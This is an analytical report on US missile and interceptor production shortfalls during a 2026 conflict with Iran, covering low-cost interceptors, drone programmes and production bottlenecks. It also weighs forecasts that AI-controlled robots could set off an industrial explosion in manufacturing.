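According to CSIS, 49% of the guided munitions in the Pentagon's 2027 request cost less than $600,000 each, and the share should pass 70% in 2031.

| Weapon | Main use | Cost each | Output or schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | Stopping ballistic missiles | $5.3 million | In production |
| PAC-3 ACE, a simpler Patriot | Air defence at shorter range | Less than half as much | Production from late 2029 |
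| Army low-cost interceptor | Air and missile defence | Under $1 million | First live firing planned for autumn 2026 |
| Missile Defense Agency low-cost interceptor | Stopping ballistic and hypersonic missiles | Under $750,000 | No date given |
| Low-cost air-launched cruise missiles | Hitting targets on land | Not given | Over 27,000 requested in five years |
| LUCAS attack drone | Hitting targets on land | $55,000 | Used in Iran |
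| Merops | Stopping drones | Under $10,000 | Army has bought 13,000 |

The Patriot price comes from Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army plans competition for lower-cost Patriot interceptor*, the ACE schedule from Defense One's *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles*, and the rest from CSIS. CSIS's price for LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, is well above the $35,000 in other reports.

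LUCAS had the fastest start. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later, according to Steckler. But SpektreWorks had an Iranian design to copy, and it is unclear how many drones it can build. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, a larger programme, did worse. It was launched in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by its August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones costing about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy, and Steckler also blames weak manufacturing.

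AI that homes in on a target could relieve a shortage of pilots as well as weapons. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Guidance that a beginner could use would shorten that time. However, Steckler finds that human pilots still outperform the available autonomous systems.

Analysts doubt that any of these weapons will soon replace Patriot or THAAD. The ACE now explodes near a missile instead of hitting it directly, and has a shorter range. Its first flight is due no sooner than early 2028. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that cheap alternatives are appearing for cruise and hypersonic missiles but not for top-tier air defence. Livingstone (2026) is more hopeful, reporting in *The arms race for cheaper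 anti-ballistic weapons is underway* that officials wanted some new anti-ballistic weapons on the battlefield by the end of 2026.

Testing is one reason for the doubt. Lockheed won the THAAD contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but years of failures followed, which the company blamed on rushed work and poor quality control. The Army did not field the first system until 2008. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 126 civilians to 30. In Breaking Defense's *There's promise — and peril — in the Army's low-cost interceptor plan, experts say* (2026), Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, asks whether enough people remain to test the new interceptors.

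Cheap interceptors may also need the same scarce parts, such as the rocket-motor nozzles and rare earth minerals that Pettyjohn names. If a Patriot hits 80% of the time and a $1 million interceptor hits 50% of the time, firing two Patriots at each missile lets 4% through and costs $10.6 million, while firing five cheap interceptors lets 3% through and costs $5 million. But the cheap interceptors use at least five rocket motors instead of two, so if nozzles are the bottleneck, the cheaper weapon could protect fewer places. The comparison also assumes that the cheap interceptor can reach a ballistic missile.

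Tom Karako of CSIS thinks using existing stocks is a more immediate remedy than building new weapons. In August he told Defense One that the United States had 140,000 JDAM kits but kept firing Tomahawks out of "extreme risk aversion". That seems to conflict with the switch to bombs in the first two weeks of the war, though he may have meant the fighting since July. The risk to aircraft was real, since Iran brought down an American F-15E in April.

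### What automation has delivered so far

Lockheed plans to more than triple its Patriot capacity while adding 50% more jobs at its plant in Camden, Arkansas. If both plans hold and the plant's other work stays the same, output per worker would roughly double. The plan includes a new centre for advanced manufacturing, but the company won't reach full capacity until 2030. CSIS reports that missile makers have raised capital spending, but it doesn't attribute any increase in output to robots or AI. A new plant at Mesquite made no usable shells because its automated machinery was unproven.

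Robots are getting cheaper but are not yet spreading quickly. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, yet the number of factory robots in the world took six years to double. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes that AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Casting rocket propellant is much harder and more dangerous than either task.

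AI also competes for factory output. Steckler describes a company that builds uncrewed ships and needs the same Caterpillar engines that data-centre builders buy in bulk for their generators.

### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar argue that these early results are weak evidence of what will happen once AI can do all physical work. New factories eventually run out of human workers, but robots can build more robots and the factories that make them, and each generation would be cheaper to make than the last. They call this process an industrial explosion. It would come after a similar acceleration in AI research, because data on physical work are expensive to collect and factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train.

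They estimate how fast the stock of robots could double at first, using today's physical technology and abundant AI.

- American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment, so factories making only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A robot that works day and night at twice the pace of an average labourer does work worth about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories would also have to go up, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

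Growth then speeds up with experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots' growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) would take the following times.

| Growth rate doubles after | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
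| Never | 10 years |
| Every 5 doublings | 7.5 years |
| Every 3 doublings | 5.4 years |
| Every doubling | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a floor of days or weeks on the doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such analogies weak evidence and points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for even a billion expert AIs to build specific technologies. It suggests picking one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the AI would need to build it. A Patriot interceptor would be a good subject.

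Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar starting speed with a different method. AGI here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. He uses government tables that list what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. If the economy reinvested everything, the industries' equipment stocks could all grow together at a maximum rate that would double output about once a year, with no new technology. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

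He expects a slow start, because the economy has few robots and its machine tools are already scarce. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

### Limits and replies

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series on the same calculation, gives growth rates for less favourable cases. The corresponding doubling times are below.

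| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Plants run around the clock, with normal maintenance | 11 months |
| Mining, oil and gas need ten times as much equipment | 2.2 years |
| Electricity comes from solar panels and batteries | 1.5 years |
| Electricity comes from nuclear plants | 1.4 years |
| New buildings start producing a year late, equipment three months late | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 1.5 years |

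Materials and energy therefore slow the doubling in *The AI Industrial Explosion* but don't stop it. Copper and similar ores might take two or three times as much equipment to mine, but this would barely matter because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is the exception, because an economy four times larger would nearly exhaust recoverable reserves. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that demand from robot factories would sharply raise energy and material prices. Davidson and Hadshar replied that producers have always got around resource limits by using less, finding substitutes and mining better. Those adjustments took time, though, and delay matters more in a war than over a century.

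Industry averages also hide the kind of limit that holds up Patriot production. A table of about 400 industries groups a certified supplier of rayon fabric for nozzles with firms that no missile depends on. The economy could have plenty of fabric and still lack the one kind engineers have approved.

Permits could hold up both factories and power plants. Binder thinks they will delay automation but not stop it, because companies would build in whichever state or country allowed it. The October court rulings on xAI's turbines show that a state's permission may not be enough.

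Some of the processes are dangerous, and robots would keep workers away from accidents like the 2025 explosion in Tennessee. Binder notes that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. But an explosion would still destroy the plant, and manufacturers would have to show that motors with propellant cast by robots were as reliable as the approved ones.

China supplies many of the batteries, rare earths and simpler chips that drones need. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because the government restricts Chinese parts in weapons. That figure may be extreme, but American labour is also expensive. Steckler says one Ukrainian drone maker pays workers about $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn over $5,000. Robots could narrow the gap in labour costs, and allies could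 supply some parts. A Ukrainian drone maker working with a British partner won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition. But Ukraine also still relies on Chinese parts, and many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers.

Some tasks may never be automated. Bara shows that people would keep a share of income if even one essential physical task could never be automated. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. His answer depends on retraining workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which leaves out this movement of workers, gives a gain of only 3.6 times when the elasticity is 0.3.

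### Destroying the enemy's factories

A defender short of interceptors can also try to reduce the number of missiles it must stop. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran's missile industry partly for this reason, and AI may have helped them find the sites.

Arms Control Wonk's *Always Be Casting* estimates that Iran could have built as many as 217 missiles a month at full capacity. By that account, Israel's June 2025 attacks left the newest and largest propellant plant, at Shahroud, largely untouched. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* reports that Iran could still build that many after the 2026 attacks.

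At two interceptors per missile, stopping 217 missiles a month would take about 5,200 interceptors a year, and stopping 50 a month would take 1,200. If both estimates were right and Iran fired every missile it made, the attacks would have saved about 4,000 interceptors a year, twice the Patriot output planned for 2030. The actual saving was probably smaller, because Iran may never have reached full capacity. Even 1,200 interceptors a year is nearly double today's Patriot output. Iran also reportedly has at least 1,700 missiles left, which would take at least 3,400 interceptors to stop.

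Analysts disagree about how lasting the damage is. FDD (2026) wrote in May that nearly 40 days of attacks had severely degraded Iran's ballistic missile force without eliminating it. In August it noted that analysts had already revised their estimates of the damage done in 2024 and June 2025 because Iran rebuilt. Small Wars Journal cites classified American assessments that Iran kept about 70% of its missiles and had rebuilt 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The White House rejected a later Bloomberg report that much of Iran's production had survived, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN REBUILDING ARSENAL*. Lamson (2026) argues in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* that rebuilding will be hard.

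Part of the disagreement may come from counting different things. Kasapoğlu writes in *Between Attrition and Adaptation* that Iran can rebuild its dispersed drone workshops much faster than its missile plants. He considers cutting off foreign suppliers as important as destroying factories. Iran probably added Russian-made weapons to its arsenal during the spring truce, according to intelligence assessments in the South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026).

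### Months, years and decades

| Limit | How to relieve it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive missiles used on drones | Buy small interceptor drones | Months |
| Interceptors spent on harmless missiles | Change firing rules, perhaps with AI | Months, if trials go well |
| Too few missiles for targets on land | Low-cost cruise missiles | One to three years |
| Too few Patriots | More motors, nozzles and approved suppliers | Three to five years |
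| Too few THAADs | New production lines | Seven years to decades |
| Too few workers for new factories | Robots that can do all physical work | Unknown |

The American Enterprise Institute calculates that producing the number of THAAD interceptors the Pentagon wants would take 27 years at 96 a year, which implies a total of about 2,600. At the planned 400 a year, producing the same number would take six and a half years once the new lines were running.

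Robots are the hardest to put a date on, because Davidson, Hadshar and Binder start their estimates from the point when AI can do all human work. Binder says nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Even if it came in 2030, total production would take several more years to double, and by then Lockheed should have tripled its Patriot output.
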